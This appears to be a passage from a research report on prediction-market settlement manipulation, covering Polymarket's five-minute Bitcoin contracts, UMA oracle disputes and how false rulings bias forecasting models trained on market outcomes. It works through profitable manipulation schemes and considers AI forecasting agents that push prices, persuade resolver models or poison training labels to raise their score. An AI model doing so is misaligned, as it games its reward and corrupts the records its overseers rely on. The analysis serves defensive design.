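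Quick payment protected the winners in Paris and Myrnohrad, where the markets settled before anyone could establish what had happened. Slower settlement would have helped there, but it can also give bettors time to interfere. The Beit Shemesh market was still open six days after the event, and bettors used the time to raise their stakes and put pressure on a witness. A market could avoid both problems by stopping trading at the deadline and then taking longer to check the record.

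The last feature these cases share is a long-shot price. The Paris and Myrnohrad bets were priced from a third of a cent to about five cents, and "no" was far cheaper than "yes" in the missile market. This fits the theory that a bettor who can force an outcome profits most when other people think it unlikely. But the support is limited, because winning long shots also attract suspicion, which makes these cases more likely to be noticed.

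A bettor could have picked a day when traders were split evenly between 21°C and 22°C, and warmed the sensor by one degree. Winning $21,398 would then have required a stake of the same size, 180 times what xX25Xx risked, but the bettor could have spread it over several accounts and days. No forum would have discussed a one-degree rise on a spring afternoon, so tampering of this kind could be common without appearing in any collection of cases.

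### How much tampering goes unseen

Nobody can estimate from these reports how often tampering happens, because they all depended on somebody noticing it. By chance, volunteers watched the Paris readings as a hobby, and Hallali's firm certified insurance at the same airport. An isolated station that nobody was watching would have been safer to tamper with. Fabian's story became public because he refused the money. If a reporter had accepted it, the result would have been a small correction that looked like good journalism.

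The number of accusations doesn't show how often tampering happens either, because losing bettors also complain about honest results. Responsible Statecraft describes many of them as living by the rule "If I win, skill. If I lose, rigged." For temperature markets, researchers could get a better estimate by comparing every reading used to settle a bet with readings from nearby stations. This would show how often large, isolated spikes occur, but it would miss one-degree changes. No such check exists for mention markets, where people bet on whether a speaker will say a particular word, because the record is accurate even if the speaker said the word to influence the bet.

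The reports give even less indication of how often an AI agent's tampering would be discovered. The Paris case drew attention partly because of the betting, which involved a new account, an outsized stake and a user who disappeared after winning. An agent that tampers to improve its training score places no bet, so it would leave none of these signs.

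## A natural experiment with five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, examined all of the roughly 16,000 Polymarket bets on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes, rather than only cases that somebody happened to notice. Polymarket launched these bets on 12 February 2026 and changed how it settled them in August. The launch and the settlement change created a natural experiment, because the researchers could compare trading before and after each one.

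### The contract and the push

Each contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute cycle is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new cycle begins every five minutes, day and night. By March, *Betting on 5-minute swings on Bitcoin price are the hot new thing* (Garcia, 2026) described such bets as a new trend. According to the data company Dune, Polymarket users traded $410 million of short-term Bitcoin contracts in the week of 23 March.

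The settlement price came from Chainlink, a price oracle that supplies outside data to programs on a blockchain. Several firms each average Bitcoin's price across many exchanges, and Chainlink publishes a median based on those averages. Until August, Polymarket compared one Chainlink price at the start of the cycle with one at the end.

A median excludes one faulty reading, but it gives much less protection here because the exchanges are connected. If Bitcoin becomes more expensive on Binance, the largest exchange, traders buy it on other exchanges and sell it on Binance until the prices nearly match. Someone who moves the price on Binance therefore moves it on the other exchanges too. Binance's price was about 0.025% above Chainlink's, and it finished on the winning side of the starting price in 85% of the cycles the researchers checked.

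Suppose Bitcoin starts a cycle at $100,000 and is at $99,970 with ten seconds left. A trader who holds 10,000 "up" contracts, bought at ten cents each, now buys $2 million of Bitcoin, which lifts the price to $100,010. The contracts pay $10,000. If the trader loses 0.05%, or $1,000, when selling the Bitcoin, the profit is $8,000 after subtracting that loss and the $1,000 paid for the contracts. This is outcome manipulation, because Bitcoin did trade above $100,000 and Chainlink recorded the price correctly.

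The Bitcoin market is large relative to the prize for moving it. In the median cycle, users traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, while traders on Binance exchanged $3.15 million of Bitcoin. But a trader who wants to change the outcome only has to outweigh the other orders in the last few seconds, and a small price move is often enough, since the median change over five minutes was 6.6 basis points.

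### What changed after the launch

Dai and colleagues divided each cycle into 30 intervals of ten seconds and measured net order flow on Binance, meaning the gap between what buyers and sellers spent on orders that traded immediately. They compared three periods:

| Period | Contracts available |
|---|---|
| 1 July to 8 October 2025 | None of those studied |
| 9 October 2025 to 11 February 2026 | Fifteen-minute and four-hour |
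| 12 February to 8 April 2026 | Five-minute as well |

Before any of the contracts existed, trading in the last ten seconds of a five-minute cycle looked like trading in the rest of it. After the five-minute contracts launched, net order flow in those seconds was 50% higher relative to the rest of the cycle, and price movements were 15% larger. About a tenth of the final movement reversed within the next ten seconds. A price change caused by news about Bitcoin's value would normally last longer, so the reversal suggests that some traders were buying or selling for another reason.

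Something else could have changed Bitcoin trading in February, so the researchers also compared cycles within the last period. In about 6% of them, the contract's price was between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, so a small move in Bitcoin's price could decide the bet. Relative to the rest of the cycle, the final order flow was 3.9 times as large in these near-even cycles as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed. A general change in the market would not explain why the extra trading was concentrated in the cycles where it could win bets.

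The fifteen-minute contracts used the same oracle and were the most heavily traded of these bets before February. They settle only on the quarter hour, when some trading programs are active anyway, so the researchers subtracted the quarter-hour pattern seen before the contracts existed. After this adjustment, the final order flow rose 7%, with no detectable effect on the size of price movements and no reversal.

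The paper's model explains why a longer contract is safer. Buy and sell orders arrive one after another, and a trader can change the result by pushing the price only if the orders have nearly balanced by the close. If 30% of orders come from traders who know Bitcoin's true value, the chance of a near balance is 26% after five orders and 10% after fifteen. Bitcoin can still end a longer contract close to its starting price, but a trader who bought the contract early is less likely to be able to change the result.

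### Flagged cycles and overturned bets

Dai and colleagues looked for the cycles most likely to contain a push by dividing the net order flow in each cycle's last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in that cycle. They flagged the top tenth, 1,613 cycles in which the final flow was at least 16 times the typical size. This measure does not use the contract's price or result. It would flag a tenth of cycles even if nobody manipulated the market, so the number flagged is not an estimate of how often manipulation happened.

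The flagged cycles were more common at night and at weekends, when less money is needed to move the price. In 304 of them, the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close and the late trading went against that side. The favourite lost in 34% of these cycles, compared with 1% of unflagged cycles. When the market was close to even, the less likely side won 65% of the time after a push towards it, compared with 41% normally.

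These figures show that large late orders could decide the bets, but they are weaker evidence of why people placed the orders. Someone who suddenly sells a lot of Bitcoin for an ordinary reason also lowers its price and can make a bet on "up" lose. The reversals and the concentration in near-even cycles are better evidence that traders moved the price deliberately, because ordinary sellers have no reason to care about the price at which a Polymarket contract started.

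### Could it be hedging?

An innocent explanation is that market makers, who earn money by standing ready to trade with everyone, were limiting their risk. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. Those purchases could push the price above the contract's threshold without anyone intending it.

Dai and colleagues give two arguments against hedging as the explanation. First, a nearly decided contract barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge, yet when late trading went against the favourite, it overturned a third of these bets. Second, in flagged cycles with an upward push, market makers gradually built up a position of about 1,350 contracts that would lose if Bitcoin rose. If they were hedging, they should have bought Bitcoin gradually too. But total net buying on Binance was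 still about zero 215 seconds into the cycle, and net buying in the last ten seconds was about $1.7 million.

A full hedge of an even contract could be as large as the observed trades, although the researchers also argue that nobody would use $1.7 million of Bitcoin to protect against a loss of at most about $1,400. In the summer of 2026, the price change over the last ten seconds had a standard deviation of about two basis points. If these changes follow a bell curve, a move of one basis point shifts the probability of an even contract paying out by about 19 percentage points. That changes the value of 1,350 contracts by about $256, roughly as much as the same move changes the value of $2.6 million of Bitcoin. Even at a probability of 95%, a full hedge would be about a quarter as large as for an even contract.

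Trading costs would make such a hedge unattractive, though, and the timing of the orders still counts against hedging as the main explanation. A market maker hedging an even contract this way would already have needed more than half a million dollars of Bitcoin at 215 seconds. Hedging may account for some of the late orders, but it is a poor explanation for most of them.

### The winning wallets

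Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of each wallet, or account. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged cycles and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria. Together they gained $8.2 million in the flagged cycles and roughly broke even in the rest. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the flagged cycles, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

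The rule selects wallets that made money in flagged cycles, so their total profit in those cycles has to be positive. The contrast with other cycles shows that most of these traders weren't simply good at predicting Bitcoin, but it doesn't rule out luck. Gamblers picked for winning the most at one roulette table would also have large winnings there and ordinary results elsewhere. A stronger test would choose the wallets using half of the flagged cycles and measure their profits in the other half.

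Luck and ordinary skill probably explain some of the profits, but not most of them. A rough estimate of how much they might contribute comes from the period after Polymarket changed its settlement rule, when the researchers flagged cycles by order flow over the whole last minute and applied the same profit test. This picked out 184 wallets with $1.1 million in profits over 79 days, compared with 921 wallets and $7.4 million under the original test in the 79 days before the change. The later profits were 15% of the earlier ones, or about 24% after adjusting for lower trading volume.

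Intent is harder to establish for any single wallet. Binance accounts are not public, so nobody can match the wallets that won to the accounts that moved the price. A wallet's owner may have pushed the price, worked with someone who did, guessed the direction of the push or been lucky. One person may also own several wallets.

The $8.2 million is also uncertain, ranging from $4.1 million to $10 million under other reasonable cut-offs for the number of cycles and the profit. The estimate leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on Binance, although the average gain of $5,096 per flagged cycle would cover a loss of up to 0.3% on a $1.7 million push. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, gave a transfer of only $1.28 million when reporting on the paper's first version in July. The November revision may measure the transfer differently.

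### Settling on an average

Polymarket announced a new settlement rule on 30 July, a month after the paper first appeared. From 7 August it used a 30-second average price for the five-minute contracts, and from 14 August a 60-second average. The starting price is now an average as well.

Suppose a trader raises Bitcoin's price by six basis points for the last ten seconds. The settlement price rises by six basis points under the old rule, but by only (50 × 0 + 10 × 6) / 60 = 1 basis point under the new one, which averages the price over the last minute. To raise the average by six, the trader would have to push the price six times as far or hold it up for the whole minute. Either would cost more and give other traders more opportunity to profit by trading against the push.

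| | 12 Feb – 8 Apr | 20 May – 6 Aug | 14 Aug – 31 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single price | Single price | 60-second average |
| Rise in final order flow since 2025 baseline | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Final order flow in near-even cycles, relative to others | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No clear difference |
| Favourites at 90% or more that lost after an opposing push | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
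| The same favourites in unflagged cycles | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

For the last column, the researchers measured the market's odds 60 seconds before the close instead of ten, because the average starts to form then. The remaining late orders no longer moved the price more than in 2025, and their effect no longer reversed afterwards. The 921 earlier winners made only $8,000 in flagged cycles after the change, and 323 of them were still trading. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because traders who win by luck rarely keep winning. The order flow and the results of the bets are stronger evidence, because neither depends on which wallets the researchers picked.

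Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute. Some trading moved earlier, but it was not concentrated in near-even cycles, and the cycles with the largest flow transferred little more money per dollar traded than the others. Bloomberg had reported on the study in mid-July, so publicity may have driven some manipulators away. Still, the pattern in near-even cycles was strong across the period up to 6 August and absent in the period from 14 August, which suggests that the new rule was the main reason it disappeared.

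### Questions that are harder to push

The study shows which features of a question make tampering easy, and these features matter for any forecaster that can influence the event. The five-minute contract had a threshold close to the current price, little time for the price to move away from it, and a result that depended on the price at a single moment. The wallets' owners are unknown, and the study doesn't show what an AI system would choose to do.

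Averaging would help with some other measurements. A five-degree spike lasting 12 minutes, like the second one in Paris, can raise a day's high by several degrees but a 24-hour average by only 0.04°C. A developer could also ask the agent to forecast a number instead of whether it will cross a threshold. A push of two basis points can turn a "no" into a "yes", but it changes a numerical answer by only two basis points.

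Questions that share a source need extra care, because an agent that manipulates the source once can win several of them. In 11 cycles, a five-minute and a fifteen-minute contract closed at the same time, both with near-even odds. The final order flow in these cycles, relative to the rest of the cycle, was about 48 times as large as in cycles where only a five-minute contract closed and its result was nearly decided. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer who writes 20 questions about one closing price should expect agents to have more incentive to manipulate that price.

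Averaging can't help with questions about a one-time event, such as whether someone says a particular word on an earnings call. For questions about a price, Dai and colleagues also suggest choosing the closing moment at random or limiting how much each person can bet. If the closing moment could fall anywhere in the last minute, a ten-second push on the price would cover it only one time in six. Betting limits would not stop an agent that pushes the price to improve its training score.

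Such an agent might also leave a different trace, because the plain Brier score would usually reward it more for pushing towards the likelier side. In the near-even flagged cycles, the favourite won 77% of the time when late trading supported it, compared with 59% normally. An auditor who looked only for overturned favourites would miss pushes towards the favourite.

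## Records of disputed resolutions

A program can settle a Bitcoin contract from a price feed, but someone has to interpret the rules to decide whether two countries have agreed to a permanent peace. When Polymarket users disagree, the final ruling usually comes from a vote by token holders of UMA, a blockchain system for settling disputed answers. Anyone who can sway that vote can corrupt a forecasting agent's score. The blockchain keeps a public record of proposals and challenges, so researchers can count disputes instead of relying on the cases that reach the news. These records all concern human bettors and voters.

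### From a proposal to a vote

UMA runs the optimistic oracle that Polymarket uses. Suppose a Polymarket question asks whether a bridge will open by 30 June, and it opens on 28 June. Settling the question can take up to five steps:

1. Someone proposes "yes" and puts up a bond, typically $750 according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge the proposal, as Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains. If nobody does, "yes" becomes the official outcome.
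3. A challenger must put up an equal bond. On Polymarket, the first challenge normally cancels the proposal and starts a new round, a step that Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traces in detail.
4. A challenge in the second round sends the question to a vote, which takes two to four days. Token holders first submit their votes in secret and then reveal them. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them, and an outcome needs 65% to win.
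5. The losing side forfeits its bond. Voters who backed the losing answer also lose some of their tokens to the majority, and UMA penalizes holders who did not vote.

The bond alone does little to protect a valuable market. Suppose a bettor buys 100,000 contracts on the wrong answer at one cent each and then proposes that answer. If someone challenges it successfully, the bettor loses the $1,000 stake and the $750 bond. If nobody does, the contracts pay $100,000. The attempt is profitable on average if the chance that nobody objects is more than about 1.7%. People on the other side of the bet provide better protection, because they stand to lose a lot of money and so have good reason to watch.

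UMA penalises voters who disagree with the majority, which encourages honesty only if voters expect most tokens to back the truth. A voter who knows that the bridge is open, but expects the largest holders to vote "no", can protect their tokens by also voting "no". Liu and colleagues point out that the winning vote also defines the correct answer, so UMA has no independent standard for punishing a dishonest majority. Its remaining defence is that a corrupt ruling should lower the price of the corrupt voters' own tokens.

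Kalshi resolves its own markets. Kota describes an operations team that checks each outcome against a source named in advance, and a committee that reviews ambiguous cases. Nobody can buy votes in this system, and a regulated company is accountable for the result. But traders have to trust that company, and its staff have to check every market. Researchers also can't count Kalshi's disputes from a public blockchain, as they can Polymarket's.

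Polymarket also has some control over its rulings. It can publish clarifications of a question's rules, and its software lets administrators pause a question or, after a safety period, settle it by hand. According to Yellow's *Did Polymarket Get It Wrong?* (2026), Polymarket overruled a 2024 decision that Barron Trump had no ties to a cryptocurrency.

### How often people challenge an outcome

According to Kota, about 1.5% of UMA proposals are challenged. Nechepurenko reconstructed Polymarket's history up to 30 November 2025 and found 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals, a rate of 1.0%. The rate ranged from 0.3% to 2.6% across versions of Polymarket's software. The version with the lowest rate uses an oracle that can restrict who may propose an outcome. Such a restriction might keep out careless proposers, but the records don't show which past questions had it.

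Of about 1,600 challenges, 1,403 restarted the question, and the median wait for a new proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the software version. Most of the rest were second-round challenges, which go to the token holders. The median time to settle those was between 67 and 90 hours.

Even a small share of questions can involve a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed markets in Polymarket's October 2025 listings, with a combined trading volume of $972 million. More than $200 million of this came from one question, whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Yellow reports over 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, already more than in all of 2025. The number of markets may have grown just as fast, so this doesn't show that disputes became more likely.

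Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes from UMA's archive up to June 2026. Voters ruled "too early" in 53.9% of them, "yes" in 24.8%, "no" in 19.3% and "unknown" in 2.0%. In the bridge example, a proposal of "no" on 20 June would be too early, even if the bridge then stayed closed past the deadline.

The rules can change while people are betting. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications issued by question creators. When matched to requests for a ruling, 83% came after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone proposed an outcome. A clarification at that stage can prevent a dispute, but it can also change the value of contracts people have already bought.

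### Error, ambiguity and manipulation

UMA's records show what people proposed and how they voted, but not what they believed, so they are a poor guide to whether a dispute involved honest error, ambiguity or manipulation. An honest error is a wrong proposal or vote made in good faith. Ambiguity means that the rules and evidence support more than one answer. Manipulation means deliberately seeking a ruling that the rules do not support.

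Liu and colleagues treat "too early" rulings as honest mistakes about timing. Most probably are, but someone who proposed a false outcome early, hoping nobody was watching, would get the same ruling. The "unknown" rulings don't measure ambiguity, because voters often settle ambiguous questions with a "yes" or "no".

A bettor may challenge a correct outcome in the hope of winning the vote, so a challenge does not prove that the proposal was wrong. Some of the 99% of proposals that nobody challenged could also be false. Checking a random sample of these unchallenged proposals against the original evidence would give a much better estimate of how many official outcomes are wrong.

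Voters' own bets are better evidence of motive. Polymarket trades are public, so a researcher can look for wallets that both voted on a question and held contracts on it. But a dishonest voter can use separate wallets for voting and betting, and a voter with money at stake may still vote honestly.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading volume reached about $7 million. A user proposed "yes" even though the two countries had not reached an agreement that met the rules. Another user challenged the proposal, but the final ruling was still "yes". Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a failed settlement, because public evidence showed that the market was not yet ready to resolve. The correct ruling would have been "too early", since a deal was still possible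 before the deadline.

An honest mistake could explain the first proposal, but it explains the ruling less convincingly, because the challenge had already drawn attention to the problem. Liu and colleagues cite a news report from 26 March in which Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack by a UMA whale, a holder of a very large number of tokens. The mineral deal is therefore the best candidate for deliberate manipulation among the well-known disputes. Proof that the whale held "yes" contracts would make the case much stronger.

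Such an attack can be very profitable, as with the long shots in Paris and Myrnohrad, because contracts on the wrong answer cost almost nothing once traders are confident of the right one.

### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

A Polymarket question asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, and disclosed the sale on 1 June in a filing with the US financial regulator. Bettors disagreed about whether a sale made by the deadline but disclosed after it should count.

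The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that people challenged two successive proposals to resolve the question as "no". On 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the question's page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." UMA's token holders ruled "no" on 3 June, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted the sale was wrong according to the official record.

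Supporters of "yes" argued that the question was about a sale, and the company's own filing proved there had been one. A trader called willo2, who reported losing $500,000, also complained that Polymarket had kept the market open on 1 June, which made little sense if new evidence could no longer count. Supporters of "no" argued that nobody outside the company could confirm the sale by the deadline. A strict cut-off has some merit because a market that accepts later evidence may never be safe to settle. But the question should have been clear from the start about whether the deadline applied to the sale or to its disclosure.

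Polymarket's note probably influenced the vote. Token holders lose money when they vote with the minority, and a statement from the exchange gives them an obvious answer to agree on. An exchange can therefore affect a ruling without voting on it.

On 3 July, two holders of "yes" contracts, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and others in a New York court. According to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), they allege breach of contract and deceptive practices. They argue that Polymarket added a new condition after the fact, and that the rules had named information from Strategy as the main source. They seek the full $1 per contract, plus legal costs.

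If the note changed the rules, the case fits the definition of resolution manipulation, although The Block's reports contain no evidence that Polymarket gained from a "no". If the note only explained the existing rules, the dispute was an honest disagreement over vague wording. Liu and colleagues list the case as ambiguous.

### The Iran peace agreement

In June 2026, Polymarket had questions on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. The rules required an agreement that clearly ended hostilities for good, and they excluded temporary agreements. Trading across all the dates eventually reached $479 million, of which $177 million was on the 15 June deadline.

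On 14 June, the two countries reached a memorandum of understanding. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes its declaration of "the immediate and permanent end of military operations". But the memorandum also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Someone proposed "yes" for the 15 June question before the text was public, and the dispute went to UMA.

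Voters had to decide whether the agreement was permanent and whether it had come in time. The rules on timing required either an official signing or public confirmation by both governments. US President Donald Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized the memorandum (The Block, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, 2026). But the official signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline. That same day, while the vote was under way, Trump told reporters that the United States could resume bombing if he didn't like the agreement.

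The token holders ruled "yes", and Polymarket settled the market accordingly. By July, fighting had resumed and some of the losing bettors were threatening to sue. The later fighting doesn't make the ruling wrong, because the question was about what the two countries had agreed, not whether they would keep to it. On permanence, honest voters could have read the text either way. The case for "no" was stronger on timing, though a voter could reasonably have accepted the two governments' statements as confirmation.

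One of the losing bettors, Omer Aganihu, analysed the vote for signs of manipulation. Of the 565 voters, the largest controlled 16.7% of the votes, the top five 41.7% and the top seven 50.3%. All seven voted "yes". He also found links between at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" and voted for it. The concentration is plausible because *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes.

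Ynetnews probably overstates the power of seven people when it concludes that they effectively decided the outcome. Together they fell short of the 65% needed to win, and The Block reported during the vote that more than 99% of voting power was behind "yes". If the final count was similar, "yes" would have had a large majority even without the seven, unless the other voters were following them.

Smaller holders who expect the whales to win have a reason to copy their votes. The secret ballot is meant to make this harder, but voters talk to one another. Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them arguing about outcomes in an online chatroom. A forecasting agent with an account there could try to sway a ruling just by posting arguments.

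Trading continued during the dispute, as it had in the missile market, and volume on the 15 June question grew from just over $120 million on the morning of 17 June to a final $177 million. When trading stays open during a dispute, large token holders can decide how they will vote and buy the matching contracts before anyone else knows their decision.

### How much stake would deter a false ruling

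Liu and colleagues calculate how much money voters would need to risk for a false ruling to be unprofitable. In their proposed system, voters commit tokens to each disputed question, and the market pays out as soon as the vote is decided. The tokens behind the winning answer then stay locked for a period, such as 48 hours, and during that time anyone can put up a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can't reverse the payout, but can confiscate the tokens of people who voted for a false answer and use them to compensate the losers.

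The system accepts a question for voting only if

required stake = possible gain from a false ruling ÷ share of votes needed to win

or more has been committed. Suppose a false ruling could earn attackers $6.5 million and they need 65% of the votes. The required stake is $6.5 million ÷ 0.65 = $10 million. The attackers would need to control 65% of that, or $6.5 million, and would lose all of it on appeal, so they could not make a profit. If voters had committed only $4 million, the attackers would need just $2.6 million and could come out $3.9 million ahead.

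Under UMA's current rules, the attackers in the second case would do even better because, as the majority, they would keep their tokens and collect penalties from the honest voters. If the scandal cut the token's price by 20%, they would lose only $520,000 on their $2.6 million holding.

The same tokens can back several questions, but voters can lose them only once. If two questions each require $6 million and voters have $10 million in total, the system can safely accept either question but not both. This matters for groups of questions like those on Iran, where one interpretation of a document can decide several markets.

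Liu and colleagues tested whether the condition is practical by simulating it on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. They used the actual stakes of UMA's voters and took each market's open interest, the total value of outstanding contracts, as the possible gain. In 24 markets, the required stake was more than all the available voters had staked together. An attack on one of these could have been profitable even if UMA had been able to confiscate the attackers' tokens.

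For the other markets, the researchers estimated what it would cost to get enough voters to check the evidence. They didn't know voters' real costs, so they tried three assumptions:

| Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward that would be enough for 99% of markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20, with help from AI | About $20 |
| $1, for five minutes' work | About $120 |
| $4, for twenty minutes' work | About $480 |

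All of these rewards are below the usual $750 bond, so the losing side's forfeited bond could pay for them. They are low because most disputed markets need only one or a few voters with large holdings. The design therefore does little to spread power among more voters, and relies on the threat of confiscation to deter large holders from voting dishonestly.

It also relies on someone appealing every false ruling and on the reviewer always being right. Traders would still need to trust an authority, as they do on Kalshi, although this one would handle far fewer cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not work for ambiguous questions, because the reviewer can't punish a false vote when there is no single true answer. The scheme would have been little help in the dispute over Strategy.

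Open interest can also understate what an attacker could gain, because it leaves out bets on other exchanges and any effect on an AI agent's training score.

### Language models as resolvers

Having a language model read a question's rules and the evidence costs a few cents, and the model has no bets of its own. Kota tested three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already closed, giving each model the same set of up to ten web sources per question. The best single model matched Kalshi's ruling 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence matched it 83.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no".

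Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others had given confidently. On the 47% of questions where all three models gave the same answer with high confidence before any debate, they were right 97.9% of the time, with about a dozen mistakes. This implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest. Kota suggests settling the unanimous cases automatically and sending the others to people.

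Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, which should in principle be harder. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. Agreement with UMA's final ruling ranged from 71.4% for a search version of GPT-4o to 89.6% for DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but a model that ignored this might have found the answer online.

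These figures measure agreement with the official ruling, not with the truth. A model that answered "too early" on the Ukraine mineral deal would have counted as wrong. Both studies also used older, weaker models, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Models were much worse at predicting which questions would lead to a dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed questions, and the models' accuracy ranged from 40% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer therefore can't rely on models like these to remove risky questions from a training set by reading the rules. Wen and colleagues suggest that disputes may depend more on how events unfold than on the wording, though wording clearly mattered in the disputes over Strategy and Iran.

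If the forecaster and the resolver are similar models, they may also misread a question in the same way. Kota found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of the three models, even though different companies built them. Suppose a forecaster and a resolver each misjudge 17% of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. When the resolver is wrong, the forecaster would make the same mistake about two-thirds of the time, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. These shared mistakes would be scored as correct, which would make the forecaster look more accurate than it is.

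The figure for forecasting could be higher or lower. Kota's models judged past events from identical evidence, which probably made their errors more alike, whereas a forecaster works from earlier information. But two copies of one model would probably share more errors than models from different companies.

A forecaster that can publish text could also try to persuade the resolver, and it may be good at guessing which arguments would convince a model like itself. Developers can reduce both risks by choosing a resolver from a different model family, having it gather its own evidence from sources the forecaster can't edit, and asking people to rule on cases where the resolver is unsure.

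## What corrupted outcomes teach a forecaster

A model learns from a falsified outcome as it would from a real one. Most people who falsify outcomes only want to win a bet, but others might want to bias the model, for example so that it understates the risk of a company defaulting.

Developers use these rulings because markets supply so many of them. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents on prediction markets, calls market outcomes "verifiable binary labels at scale" and suggests training on them with the Brier score. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) also takes its benchmark answers from oracle rulings. Its test set has only 18 markets, so one false "yes" on an event that a model gave a 2% chance would worsen the model's average Brier score by about 0.05.

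### False rulings and long shots

Suppose a type of event has a true probability p, and a share e of the rulings on it are wrong at random. The record then shows "yes" with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, or p + e(1 − 2p). A model trained on this record gets its best expected score by reporting that figure instead of p. If 1% of rulings are wrong, the best report for a 2% event is 2.96%.

Bettors are unlikely to cause errors equally in both directions, because they profit most by making a cheap "yes" contract pay out. If 2% of true "no" outcomes are falsely ruled "yes", and no true "yes" outcomes are ruled "no", the best report for an event with probability p is p + 0.02(1 − p). For an event with a true probability of 2%, the best report is 3.96%.

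| True probability | Best report if 1% of rulings are flipped at random | Best report if 2% of "no" cases become "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.96% | 3.96% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 98% | 97.04% | 98.04% |

False "yes" rulings distort the record most for unlikely events, because these produce many "no" cases to falsify and few real "yes" cases. Of 10,000 events with a 2% chance, about 200 happen and 9,800 don't. Falsifying 2% of the 9,800 adds 196 "yes" rulings, almost doubling the total. If the events had a 50% chance, falsifying 2% of the "no" cases would add only 100 "yes" rulings to about 5,000 real ones.

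A false "yes" also has a large effect on the training step that uses it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, forecasting 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, and training compares their Brier scores without dividing by the standard deviation. After a correct "no", the 5% attempt scores 0.0015 worse than the average. After a false "yes", it scores 0.0435 better. It would take about 29 correct "no" rulings on similar questions to cancel that one push towards higher forecasts.

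The trained model would still look well calibrated: events it puts at 4% would seem to happen 4% of the time. Test questions from the same market contain the same kind of errors, so a forecast of 3.96% matches their official results, while an accurate forecast of 2% looks too low. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need independently checked outcomes for about 650 questions about events this unlikely.

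Whether the corrupted figure is harmful depends on what people use it for. An insurer that relied on 3.96% would charge almost twice the fair price for covering a 2% risk. A bettor on the same exchange would want the 3.96% forecast, because contracts pay according to the ruling rather than the event itself.

The damage can be much greater if false rulings cluster. Suppose 1% of all "no" cases are wrongly ruled "yes", and all of these errors fall on one kind of weather question that makes up 5% of the "no" cases. The error rate for those questions is then 20%, and a model that can recognize them from their wording would learn to report 21.6% for a 2% event. Its forecasts on other subjects would be unaffected, so an average over all questions would hide most of the problem.

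### Attacks aimed at the model

Someone who wanted to bias a forecaster on one subject might therefore need only a few false rulings. Afifi and colleagues trained on 2,113 questions, and 1% of those is about 21. The attacker would have to guess which questions the developer will use, which is easier if the developer picks the most heavily traded ones.

Private questions are harder to target. Chai and colleagues had a language model write some of their training questions from about 800 web sources, with resolution dates three to seven days ahead. Nobody outside the project would normally know about such questions or bet on them. However, this also means that no opposing bettors have a reason to expose a wrong answer. In this project, the rewards came from a grading model, so false outcomes would not have affected those rewards.

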